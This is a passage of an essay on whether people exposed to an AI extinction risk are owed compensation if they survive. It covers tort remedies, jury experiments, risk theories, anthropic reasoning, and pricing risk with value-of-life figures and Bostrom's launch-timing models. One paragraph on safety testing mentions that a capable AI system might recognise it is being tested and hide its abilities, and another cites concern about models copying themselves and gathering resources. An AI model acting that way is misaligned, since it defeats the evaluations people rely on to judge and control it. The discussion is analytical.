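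Landowners sell permission to build, but nobody sells permission to risk human extinction. This difference weakens the argument the exposed might make that a developer should likewise pay what they could reasonably have charged. If all eight billion people had a veto, the last one to sign could demand nearly the whole profit, and anyone who refused at any price would stop the project. Others, such as a woman who hopes that AI will cure her terminal illness, might have paid the developer to go ahead. A court could imagine a more orderly bargain, but it would have to invent most of the terms.

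The other remedy is disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up what they gained by the wrong, whether or not anyone else lost by it. Adar and Perry would normally measure the gain by what the defendant saved on precautions and add any further profit the wrong made possible. They think the remedy is fairest when a defendant knowingly skipped precautions to save money.

Suppose the company in the opening example saved $2 billion by skipping a year of safety tests, and earned another $50 billion by reaching the market first. If the survivors could prove both figures, they could ask for $52 billion, or $6.50 each if it were shared equally among eight billion people. They couldn't ask for profits a careful company would also have made.

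Neither remedy is compensation in the strict sense, because the amount depends on what the company gained. Suppose two companies each expose everyone to a 1 in 100 risk, and one becomes rich while the other goes bankrupt without earning anything. The survivors' experience is the same, but only the first company has profits to share. The payment also leaves survivors better off than if the danger had never existed, whereas compensation would only return them to where they would have been.

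Some lawyers would disagree about the fee. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court treated awards like the one in *Wrotham Park* as compensation for losing a valuable asset, the right itself. That reasoning makes sense for a covenant, which has a price, but is harder to apply to a right against being endangered, which the survivors never meant to sell and still have.

Adar and Perry also discuss awards equal to the expected harm, but these would mainly serve to deter unreasonable risk-taking. Of all these remedies, disgorgement best supports Bostrom and colleagues' proposal that people exposed to the risk should share in the benefits of AI. However, it supports a narrower version that covers only gains from wrongful risks and so exempts careful developers.

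### What people think in experiments

Because juries decide many real cases, ordinary people's intuitions matter as well as philosophers' intuitions about roulette. In *Doing Wrong Without Creating Harm* (2010), Darley, Solan and colleagues asked ordinary people how to deal with someone who puts another person in harm's way. The cases varied in whether harm followed and whether the conduct was innocent, negligent or reckless. One scenario involved exposure to a toxic substance, after which some people may fall ill much later and others never do.

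The participants' views on compensation depended on whether the harm had occurred, but this had little effect on their views on punitive damages, fines and prison terms, which depended on how badly the wrongdoer had behaved. If the same pattern holds for AI, the public might want to punish a reckless developer even if everyone survived, but would see little reason to compensate the survivors.

Most participants who read about a toxic exposure that involved no negligence still held the person behind it responsible, in circumstances where US courts would not. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 84 people, most of them undergraduates, read about a chemist who makes carpet glue in a rented garage. A chemical escapes and gives a neighbour a stroke. The table gives the percentage who thought the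 chemist should pay the neighbour's medical costs.

| | Garage among homes | Garage among factories |
|---|---|---|
| The chemist was careless | 100% | 95% |
| A part failed through no fault of his | 88% | 61% |

The chemist's carelessness made a larger difference to punishment. On a scale from 1 (no punitive damages) to 7 (the maximum), the average was 3.90 when he was careless and 2.15 when he wasn't. Some participants may not have believed he was blameless in the second version, because on average they rated his conduct about halfway between innocent and negligent.

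Participants in the four experiments were more willing to impose liability without fault for some activities than for others. Most imposed none when the person who caused the accident was not acting for a company and the risk was an ordinary one that people impose on each other. An AI developer could not easily use either excuse, since it is a business and the girl in Azerbaijan poses no comparable danger to it. But someone is hurt in every story, so the experiments can't show whether people would make a careful developer pay survivors who were only exposed to the risk.

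Even the earlier experiments are an imperfect guide, because someone who refuses to compensate a victim for a risk that came to nothing may be assuming that the victim would have been paid if the harm had occurred. Darley and colleagues still give good reasons to care about lay opinion, including that people may be less willing to obey laws that seem unjust to them.

When harm had not yet occurred but still might, the participants preferred something like escrow, with money set aside for the victim and released only if the harm occurred. This makes sense for a toxic chemical, because the money will be there if the victim falls ill and can go back to the company if she doesn't. For extinction, escrow is as useless as a guarantee. However much a developer set aside, the people exposed to the risk would never receive any of it, because no one would be left to collect if the catastrophe happened,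 and the developer would get the money back if it didn't.

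## Why a promise to compensate victims is worthless against extinction

Setting money aside for victims makes sense for most dangers. If McCarthy is right that a reliable promise of payment already compensates people for the risk, survivors of ordinary dangers usually have nothing left to claim. Survivors of an extinction risk may still have a claim, because nobody could have kept such a promise after an extinction.

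### Two ways to pay for a risk

Under McCarthy's Risk Thesis, a driver infringes a right of everyone he passes, so he seems to owe all of them money. To avoid that conclusion, McCarthy says that compensating someone for bearing a risk means giving her something that makes her prospects as good as they would have been without the risk.

He describes two rules that would achieve this. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes a risk pays the risk-bearer for it, whatever the outcome. Suppose a man gives his neighbour a one in ten chance of losing $100. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about how much money she can expect to have on average, a payment of $10 makes up for the risk. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays her the full $100 if she loses it because of him, and nothing otherwise. This guarantees that she ends up no worse off. Before anyone knows the outcome, a one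 in ten chance of receiving $100 is worth $10 to her, the same as the direct payment.

If she keeps her $100, she may feel that she got nothing for the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that the guarantee itself was her compensation. Similarly, a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down was still insured against fire for the year, even though the insurer never paid him anything.

Negligence law looks much like the Natural Lottery Rule, since people who suffer no injury normally get no damages. McCarthy thinks there are good practical reasons for this. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, paying people for the risk itself would require 10,000 times as many payments as guaranteeing compensation to those who are harmed. It would also require finding out who had endangered whom, which is much harder than finding the people who got hurt, and estimating the probability of harm, which is notoriously difficult.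 A guarantee of full payment makes the estimate unnecessary because it covers a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a million equally well, which McCarthy calls "a truly delightful feature" of the rule. Lower costs help both sides, since people can go on doing useful things that carry some risk, and more of the money reaches the people it is meant for.

Handfield and Pisciotta also propose the Hybrid rule, under which everyone who imposes a risk pays but only the injured are compensated. Suppose ten people drive, and each gives each of the others a 5% chance of an injury that costs $200 to put right. Each driver owes $10 (5% of $200) for each of the other nine, or $90 in total, and a driver who gets hurt receives the full $200. The rule is attractive for AI, where several companies may add to the same danger, because a company's bill would depend on the risk it took rather than on whose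 system caused the accident.

### What the promise leaves uncovered

McCarthy is careful to say that a guarantee compensates fully only if the person who gave it is certain to honour it, and he admits that real people aren't. The shortfall is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the victim's loss in money, and *q* the chance that a victim gets paid in full. The risk costs her *pL*. The guarantee is worth *pqL*, because she collects only if the harm occurs and the money then arrives. The part of the risk that the guarantee leaves uncovered is

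*pL* − *pqL* = *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

If the risk of death is 1%, as in the opening example, and the loss of a life is valued at a round $10 million, the risk costs each person $100,000.

| Chance that a victim gets paid in full | Value of the guarantee | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 |

After an ordinary accident, compensation is usually possible. A careless driver who kills someone may have no savings, but he probably has insurance, and a court can make the insurer pay the victim's family. Extinction removes the victim, her heirs, the company, its insurers and the courts on the same day, so the chance of payment is zero. A company could promise every person on Earth a trillion dollars in the event of extinction without ever having to pay.

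The Hybrid rule pays only the injured, so it fails for the same reason. So does McCarthy's suggestion for people frightened by a risk. He would promise them something beyond full compensation if the harm occurs, but they would never receive it either.

A direct payment doesn't have this problem, because the recipient can have the money without suffering the harm. It is therefore the only one of these arrangements that could compensate anyone for a risk of extinction. If no developer has made such a payment, the people exposed to the risk have received nothing for it, so they may have a claim that survivors of an ordinary danger lack. Bostrom and colleagues thought the case for paying people for risk was strongest where full compensation after the injury is impossible. This fits the formula, in which the uncovered part grows as the chance of payment falls.

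The argument also applies to some disasters short of extinction. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people able to sue, but compensation of $10 million for each of 800 million deaths would total $8 quadrillion. No company could pay more than a tiny fraction of that. People exposed to the risk of such a disaster that never happened would therefore have nearly as good a claim as people exposed to an extinction risk.

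### Losses that money cannot replace

Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Some losses may also be impossible to compensate fully, even if the payer is rich and honest. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case they call Incurable Cancer, from McCarthy's *Liability and risk* (1996). Scientists conducting an experiment in a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of getting a fatal cancer. Nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If she doesn't, she can expect a long and happy life.

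A court could wait and award damages only if Jones falls ill, but it is hard to think of a sum that would make up for imminent death. Before the accident, she might have agreed to run such a small risk for a modest fee. Handfield and Pisciotta therefore suggest that the scientists immediately pay her whatever would have persuaded her to accept the risk beforehand. Presumably she could keep the money if the cancer never came. This proposal is the closest precedent in the literature for the survivors' claim, but it comes from philosophers, and Handfield and Pisciotta know of no court that has entirely dropped the requirement that the defendant caused some harm.

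*Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 1991) explains what money fails to do for someone like Jones by distinguishing two kinds of compensation. The first helps people go on doing what they did before, as an artificial leg does for a man who has lost his own. The second offers people different pleasures in the hope that they will be about as happy overall, as when a widow is given a Mediterranean cruise. Even if the cruise works, she will be as well off but "differently off". Where a loss has no close substitute, only the second kind is available, and it can't help people who have died because they can't enjoy other pleasures.

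People seem to understand when they buy insurance that money can't replace some losses. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. That suggests that keeping her breast is worth $100,000 to her. If an insurer offered her $20 of cover per dollar of premium, a fair price for a 5% risk, she could insure the full $100,000 for another $5,000. But she might reasonably insure only her medical bills, because the money wouldn't give her back what she had lost. Goodin also mentions a vicar whose church had insured a £100,000 Constable for £2,000. After thieves took it, he explained that the church had never meant to sell the painting and could never replace it.

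The woman would rather spend her money on being safe, or have it while she is well, than collect a large sum after losing something irreplaceable. This is a reason to prefer direct payment for any serious risk of death, even when the payer is certain to honour a guarantee. It is also a reason to prefer prevention to either. Goodin's first recommendation is that governments should try to prevent irreplaceable losses before they consider compensating people for them. A payment of $100,000 makes the recipient safer only if the prospect of paying it makes the developer more careful.

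### Payment before the outcome and payment on survival

A developer could pay people directly while the danger lasts, or it could owe them money only once everyone has survived. Proposals for "apocalypse insurance", which would make AI developers pay for the risk in advance, take the first approach. People who are paid early can use the money whatever happens, so someone who expects the worst could spend a $100,000 payment on a long holiday.

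Compensation paid only if the recipient survives must be larger than a guaranteed payment, because the recipient might not live to get it. If the probability of extinction is *p*, a promise to pay *X* is worth (1 − *p*)*X* beforehand, so covering the whole risk of a loss *L* takes a payment of *pL*/(1 − *p*), compared with *pL* if payment were guaranteed. For a loss of $10 million, a 1% risk requires about $101,010 instead of $100,000. At 10% the sums are $1.11 million and $1 million, and at 50% they are $10 million and $5 million.

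A homeowner pays a small insurance premium in the years without a fire so that she will have a lot of money if her house burns down. Survivors of an extinction risk would get money only if the disaster did not happen, so the payment would make no sense as protection.

The survivors' claim to compensation makes more sense if they are compared with an insurer. An insurance company charges for carrying a risk and keeps the premium even if no loss occurs. The survivors carried the risk of the developer's project, since they would have borne the loss if it had gone wrong, but they have not yet received a premium. The comparison isn't perfect, because the insurer agreed to carry the risk and the survivors did not, but it would be strange to count that against them.

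Paying on survival also has practical advantages. Recipients will have lasting use for the money only if they survive, and by then a successful developer may have the profits to pay them. But this is another promise, and if there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep it, it covers only half the risk. The company might by then be bankrupt or have moved its money elsewhere, and since everyone had survived, many people would agree with it that the danger had been exaggerated.

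The payment also has to depend on the size of the risk, because a flat payment would cost more dangerous developers less on average. Suppose a law made every developer pay each survivor $100,000. A company that took a 1% risk of extinction would expect to pay $99,000 per person, whereas one that took a 50% risk would expect to pay only $50,000, because there would be a 50% chance that nobody survived to be paid.

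### Whether survival cancels the debt

Goodin defines compensation as the exact equivalent of what someone lost. By the time survivors bring a claim, they know they still have their lives and their health. If a developer gave each of them $101,010, they would be better off than if the danger had never existed.

A payment made before the outcome also fails to match the loss. Imagine 100 equally likely outcomes, in one of which everyone dies. Someone who receives $100,000 in advance is overpaid by that amount in each of the other 99, or $9.9 million in total. In the outcome where everyone dies, she loses $10 million, so she is underpaid by $9.9 million. The figures balance on average, but only one outcome will happen, and whichever it is, she won't receive exactly what she lost, as she would under a guarantee that somebody could honour.

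Goodin's account of compensation makes the difficulty worse. In a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), he argues that its purpose is to let people carry on with plans they had good reason to rely on. The student who dropped out of medical school because she expected the world to end could appeal to this, but the girl in Azerbaijan went on with her life as before, so on Goodin's account there is nothing to restore. Hurd puts it more bluntly in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), applying the maxim "no harm, no foul" to someone who walks beneath a heavy safe that doesn't fall, and who never learns it was there.

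McCarthy can reply that the developer owed the debt as soon as it imposed the risk, and that later good luck didn't cancel it, just as a year without fires doesn't oblige an insurer to refund its premiums. This reply depends on his assumption that expected consequences are what count.

Handfield and Pisciotta also defend him by arguing that he only needs risk to be a wrong, not a harm, and that whether it was a wrong depends on the evidence available at the time. On this view, learning that humanity survived an AI system shouldn't excuse the developer.

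Handfield and Pisciotta also answer the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who objects that a theory based on risk can't explain why courts measure damages by what the victim actually lost. They say it can, because a guarantee to pay for any actual loss is full compensation for the risk. If that is why courts measure damages this way, the reason no longer applies when the guarantee is worthless. A court that refused to pay survivors because they had lost nothing would be following the rule in a case its justification doesn't cover.

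This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that people can owe money for risk. It won't persuade someone who thinks compensation can make up only for losses that actually happened. On that view, survivors are owed no compensation and would have to rely on other remedies, such as a share of the developer's gains.

### Paying afterwards for permission that nobody gave

Handfield and Pisciotta note that paying someone like Jones for permission to expose her to a risk may differ from compensating her afterwards. They set this complication aside, but it matters more when the risk is extinction.

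Goodin imagines someone selling his house without asking him. The seller says he got an exceptionally good price, and that Goodin would have agreed if anyone had been able to reach him. Goodin replies that, whatever he might have done, he did not agree. No one can be sure what people would have accepted, either. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents how much money would compensate them for having to move, 8% said they wouldn't move at any price. Some people would surely say the same about a risk of extinction.

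The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that people may impose risks on others without asking if they commit beforehand to compensating anyone who gets hurt. That commitment is empty in the case of extinction, because no one would be left to compensate. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, thinks the suggestion also fails more generally. She quotes Peter Railton's objection that it turns compensation into "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends", and gives the example of a bully who pays his victim in full each time and then does it again.

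Hayenhjelm argues that compensation paid after a wrong can put it right if it expresses sincere regret and an intention not to repeat the act. Nobody can sincerely regret something they are still planning to do, so compensation offered beforehand can't do this or, by itself, make the risk permissible. She also holds that needlessly exposing people to a risk may wrong all of them, including those who escape injury, and that a later payment can put this right.

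If she is correct, a company can't buy permission to release its system by announcing that it will give every survivor $101,010. If it releases the system anyway and everyone lives, it may still owe them compensation. And if it pays them while training a successor that is just as dangerous, it is behaving like the bully.

### The pedestrian and the car

If survivors of an extinction risk can claim compensation, it may seem that every pedestrian narrowly missed by a car can too. Had the car killed her, she could not have collected damages for her own death, just as humanity could not have collected damages for its extinction.

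A pedestrian who is run over and killed cannot collect compensation, but her family can. Many people buy life insurance because they care what happens to their children, so they value money that would go to their children after they die. A promise of compensation for being run over is therefore worth something to most pedestrians, though little to someone with no family or favourite charity. A promise of compensation for extinction has no such value, because the children would die too.

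The pedestrian also imposes risks on others. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that people should be liable for injuries when they imposed a greater risk on the victim than the victim imposed on them. As Hurd explains his view, two pilots who share the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither is automatically liable if they collide. A homeowner poses no danger to the aircraft overhead, so if one falls on her roof, its owner has to pay. Most pedestrians drive or cycle on other days, so they and the drivers who pass them are more like the two pilots. The girl in Azerbaijan is like the homeowner, since nothing she does could wipe out an AI company. Employees of two rival AI companies might be unable to claim against each other's employers, because each group helps endanger the other, but their children could.

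Fletcher himself requires an injury, but Hurd argues that his reasoning makes the injury irrelevant, because if everyone has a right to equal security, imposing the extra risk already breaches it. It would follow, she objects, that people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms". Comparing a man who keeps a pit bull with his neighbour would also require adding up the dangers from the neighbour's tractor, pond, boomerang and rat poison. It is also unclear which risks are of the same kind, since an ocelot that pounces from trees and a safe that hangs over the pavement are both, in a sense, risks from above. These problems of comparison are serious when two people's risks are roughly equal, but they matter less here because no way of sorting and adding up risks would make the girl as dangerous to the developer as the developer is to her.

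Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and how its benefits are distributed. The girl has a strong claim on avoidability, because the developer could have waited and she could do nothing. The strength of her claim on benefits depends on whether the new medicines ever reach her village. On Slavny's view, those who gained least from AI would have the strongest claims.

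The two cases also differ in consent. People who use roads accept a certain amount of traffic, and in a democracy they can vote for lower speed limits. Hayenhjelm describes a community where everyone agrees to build a nuclear power plant, and those who live next to it receive extra money because they bear more of the risk. No comparable agreement covers a risk of human extinction.

Together these replies deal with the risks of ordinary traffic. If a life is valued at $10 million, a careful driver who gives a passer-by a one in ten million chance of death imposes a cost of $1 on her, and she probably imposes about as much on other people. Handfield and Pisciotta would allow a simpler answer, which is to define risk so that people who take proper care don't count as imposing any.

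The case of a drunk driver is harder to dismiss. Suppose he exposes a woman to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which costs her $10,000, and the prospect of damages for her family makes up for half of that. She didn't consent, and she wasn't drunk too. The argument implies that he owes her $5,000 even though he missed. McCarthy accepts that in a very few cases people owe compensation for a risk that harmed nobody, and this might be one of them. But it would probably cost more than $5,000 to find the woman, establish how drunk he was and work out how close he came.

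Some of the costs of compensating people for exposure to a risk are smaller when the risk is extinction. Nobody has to identify the people who were at risk, because everyone was. A single payment could cover years of exposure. But someone would still have to estimate the probability of extinction, which a guarantee to compensate victims would have made unnecessary.

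## Proving and pricing a risk after everyone has survived it

Survivors of an extinction risk can't measure it by counting deaths, because there will be none whether the danger was tiny or they were extremely lucky. A developer will say its system can't have been very dangerous because the world is still here. Survivors will answer that nobody would be alive to bring a claim if the system had caused extinction.

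### What survival proves

Suppose the survivors are sure that the risk was either 50% or 1%, and that beforehand they had no reason to favour either figure. At 50%, they had a 0.5 chance of living through it. At 1%, they had a 0.99 chance. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, weights each figure by how likely it made what actually happened. The probability that the risk was only 1% is therefore

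0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Survival should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 66%.

Others would say that it should stay at 50%, because survivors could only have observed survival. This idea comes from work on natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) imagine a giant eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 45 end in extinction, and 5 have an eruption that people survive. Survivors therefore live in one of 55 histories, and only 5 of those, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. A geologist among them who took 1 in 11 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as eruptions get deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that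 people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. A Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth would clearly have some reason to think the danger was low if she learned that life on Earth had survived. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence. He also knows that he is the human and not the Martian, but that isn't evidence about volcanoes. Thomas accepts that eruptions are rarer in histories with survivors. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare in general, and the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

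The shadow is tempting because it resembles the real mistake of trusting a biased sample. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and shouldn't conclude that the pond has no small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on how she got the net. If someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. The survivors' existence is more like the second net, because it depended on how dangerous the system was.

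The case of the sleeping woman supports the same conclusion. Suppose her housemate tossed a coin to choose between a gun with a 50% chance of firing and one with a 1% chance. A paramedic who finds her unhurt should think that the housemate probably used the safer gun. It would be strange for her to disagree just because she couldn't have considered the question if she had died.

The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome determines how many people will ever exist. That assumption is open to dispute, as Thomas expects. Still, ordinary updating looks like the better view, so developers can fairly cite survival in their favour.

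It doesn't help them much, though. The survivors' estimate of the risk, averaged over the two figures, falls from 25.5% to about 17%, which is still appalling. Survival hardly distinguishes between less extreme figures. Someone who began by thinking 10% and 1% equally likely would end up only 52% confident in 1%.

### What the developer could have known

The survivors' claim to have been wronged depends on what the developer could reasonably have believed when it acted, and it couldn't have known then that everyone would live. Their survival matters only if they must show how great the objective risk was.

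Before the first test of a nuclear weapon, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable". Scientists now know that ignition was impossible, so anyone who says that the people of 1945 have a complaint must base it on what those in charge did not know. The report Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so a careful judge would also ask for anything the physicists wrote about the problem before the test.

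Modern developers publish their doubts sooner. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report stated that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that fully characterizing these risks would take further research. Häggström finds the resemblance eerie. With such a statement, survivors don't have to reconstruct what the company thought. It doesn't show that the release was reckless, though, because "probably not" may have been a sensible reading of good evidence.

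Forecasts of extinction are easy to find but hard to use as evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of doom at about 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to build. Each of them could reply that the figure covered AI as a whole, not any particular system. Low public forecasts are also problematic as a defense for a company. Growiec and Prettner note that forecasters on a platform that awards points for accuracy can safely predict that humanity will survive, because the points won't matter if everybody dies.

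Internal documents could connect the danger to one system and one decision. The most useful would be the company's own risk estimate for that release, or a message from someone on the safety team who asked for another month and didn't get it. But if only written estimates counted, a company would be safest never making one, so the standard also has to cover what a developer should have found out. Häggström would go further and make developers show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. That would help survivors, who don't have the developer's files. It would also come close to a ban for now, because he thinks current safety tests can't show this.

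He doubts the tests because no finite number of them can cover every situation a system will meet, and because a clever enough system may realize it is being tested and hide what it can do. Passing is therefore weak evidence of safety, though failing is much stronger evidence of danger. In a simple model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. One pass raises confidence in the lower figure to 66%, exactly as much as surviving the release would. One failure makes the higher figure 50 times as likely as the lower. If the choice is instead between 20% and 10%, even ten passes in a row, with no change to the system, would leave a tester only about 76% confident in the lower figure. So passing the tests gives a company a modest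 defence, but it has almost none if the system failed a good test and the company released it anyway.

### The price of a 1% risk

Once there is an agreed figure for the risk, the survivors need to turn it into money. The $10 million for a life in the earlier examples is about what US government agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

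The economist Charles Jones applies this value to extinction in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025). For a 1% risk, he gets the same $100,000 per person as before, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). As a rough check, he compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

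Jones then builds a model in which a typical person divides her income between consumption and making AI safer. The risk of extinction is 1% if she spends nothing, and extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Her remaining life is worth 180 times what she consumes in a year, and she gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade. If the risk is only 0.5%, or if a life is worth only $5 million, the figure is 8.3%. When Jones varies his assumptions at random, the best amount averages more than 8%, but it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

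These results concern what people should pay to prevent a danger, whereas the survivors want to know what the developer should have paid them to put up with one. The two amounts are nearly the same for a small risk, so $100,000 per person is a reasonable starting point for a 1% risk. For eight billion people, that is $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

A payment of $100,000 may be too much for some people and too little for others. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans can afford. Output per person in Azerbaijan is roughly a tenth of the American level, so if the value of life scaled with income, the girl who has never heard of AI would get about $10,000 for the same danger. It is hard to see why the developer should owe her less because she is poor, even if that is what her family would pay for safety. The $10 million figure also comes from dangers such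 as road accidents and risky jobs, in which the victim's children usually survive. Most parents would presumably want more to accept a 1% risk of dying along with their children.

### Why the price rises faster than the risk

A 10% risk costs more than ten times as much as a 1% risk, because a second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first, and at some point more money hardly helps at all. In the earlier calculations for payment on survival, the ratio was close to ten because every extra dollar counted the same as the last.

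Let *w* be a woman's consumption over the rest of her life, *u*(*w*) a measure of how good that life is for her, and 0 the value of being dead. A developer exposes her to a probability *p* of death and pays her an extra *c* if she survives. The payment makes up for the risk when the gamble is exactly as good for her as the life she had:

(1 − *p*)*u*(*w* + *c*) = *u*(*w*)

Suppose *u*(*w*) = 7 − 1/*w* and her present consumption is 1. Her utility is now 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it to 7. Solving the equation gives a price of *c* = 6*p*/(1 − 7*p*). The table compares this price with the one she would ask if it rose in proportion to the risk, both as multiples of her present consumption.

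| Risk of extinction | Proportional price | Price from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 2 |
| 14% | 0.84 | 42 |
| 1 in 7 or more | 0.86 or more | No sum is enough |

To accept a 1% risk, she needs to be about 6.5% richer for the rest of her life. At 10%, she needs three times her present income. At 1 in 7, she should turn down any offer. The best life that money could buy scores just under 7, and she would have only a 6 in 7 chance of living it, so its expected score is slightly less than the 6 she already had for certain.

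The exact figures depend on a utility function that nobody has measured. The function used here has the same shape as the one in Jones's model, but the 7 is arbitrary. Jones values the life of an average American, who has about 40 years left and consumes $56,000 a year, at $10 million, or about 4.5 times her remaining consumption. Replacing the 7 with 5.5 would match this and raise the risk at which she refuses any payment from 14% to about 18%. With a function that has no ceiling, there is no such point. For example, *u*(*w*) = 6 + ln *w* gives almost the same price at 1%, but she would accept 1.7 times her consumption for a 14% risk and about 400 times for a 50% risk. It is therefore safer to conclude that the price rises with the risk than to conclude that there is any particular limit.

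The rise also makes it harder to divide the compensation between companies. Suppose two companies each impose a 5% risk, one after the other. In the first example, she needs 0.46 from the first company. By the time the second arrives, she is richer, so she has more to lose and extra money is worth less to her. She therefore needs another 1.38, three times as much for the same risk. A fair rule would probably split the total equally, since neither company should pay less because it acted first.

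The equation gives the price at which the woman would have agreed to the risk beforehand. If she would not have agreed at any price, it shows that the developer should not have gone ahead, and the amount it owes now would have to be based on something else, such as the profits it made by doing so. Otherwise, a developer that took a 1% risk could owe a large sum while one that took a 20% risk owed nothing because no sum was large enough, which would be absurd.

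### What the exposed received in return

So far the woman has been offered only money for the danger. Developers can reply that the people exposed have already been compensated, because they also received a chance of enormous benefits worth far more than any sensible price for the risk.

Bostrom gives the most ambitious version of this reply, though he is writing about when to build superintelligence and not about compensation. Building it, he argues, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will follow within decades. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability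 *x* of killing everyone at once then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Even if the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

In the opening example, the 1% risk cut the average person's life expectancy by 0.4 years, while the 99% chance of another 1,360 years added about 1,346. On those figures she gained far more than she lost and has no grounds for complaint.

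These comparisons are with a world that never builds superintelligence. The survivors will prefer to compare their situation with a slower and safer project, which Bostrom's other models allow. In those models, about 2.5% of people die each year before the new medicine arrives. This weakens the case of the survivors in the opening example. Even if another year of work would have removed the whole 1% risk, the average person would have lost more by waiting than she gained. Only a delay of less than about five months would have been in her interest. But the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years, a delay of just over a year would have been worth it, and the company made her prospects worse by skipping a year of safety tests.

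The models don't justify a more reckless developer launching immediately, even if life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400 years. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work halves it. The best time to launch is then after 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to about 3%. Launching immediately gives the average person 1,120 expected years of life, compared with about 1,270 if the developer waits.

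Economists don't agree that the benefits are so large. Growiec and Prettner find that with a realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the danger could not be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if the benefits of wealth can grow without limit, as in the second utility function above. Much of the disagreement is over what success would bring. Growiec and Prettner's good outcome is an economy of abundance, where extra wealth matters less and less as people get richer. Bostrom mostly counts extra years of life, and at first he values each one equally. Jones also reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. When Bostrom later assumes that people value each extra year less than the last, he finds that they should usually wait somewhat longer. He also notes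 that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

Whatever their size, the benefits must be counted the same way as the danger. A developer that deducts the value of a chance of a cure, even one that never came, can't also say that a chance of death is worth nothing because nobody died. If only actual results count, the survivors lost nothing, but the developer gets no credit for a cure that never came. Survivors who claim compensation for a pure risk are relying on chances, so they have to accept that their chance of a longer life reduces what they are owed.

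### Who gained, and who was asked

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. For the poor, this holds only if the gains reach them, since an average of 1,400 years does not help someone who will not get the medicine. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in the project might gain more than others, but leaves that question out of the paper.

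It can't be left out here, because a thousand extra years of life for a shareholder in California don't compensate the girl in Azerbaijan for the danger to her. The developer would have to show that she too had a real chance of benefiting. The simplest way would be to ensure that she did, for instance by committing in advance to supply the new medicines in her village at a price her family could afford. This would give her the share of the gains that Bostrom and his co-authors recommended for her in 2020.

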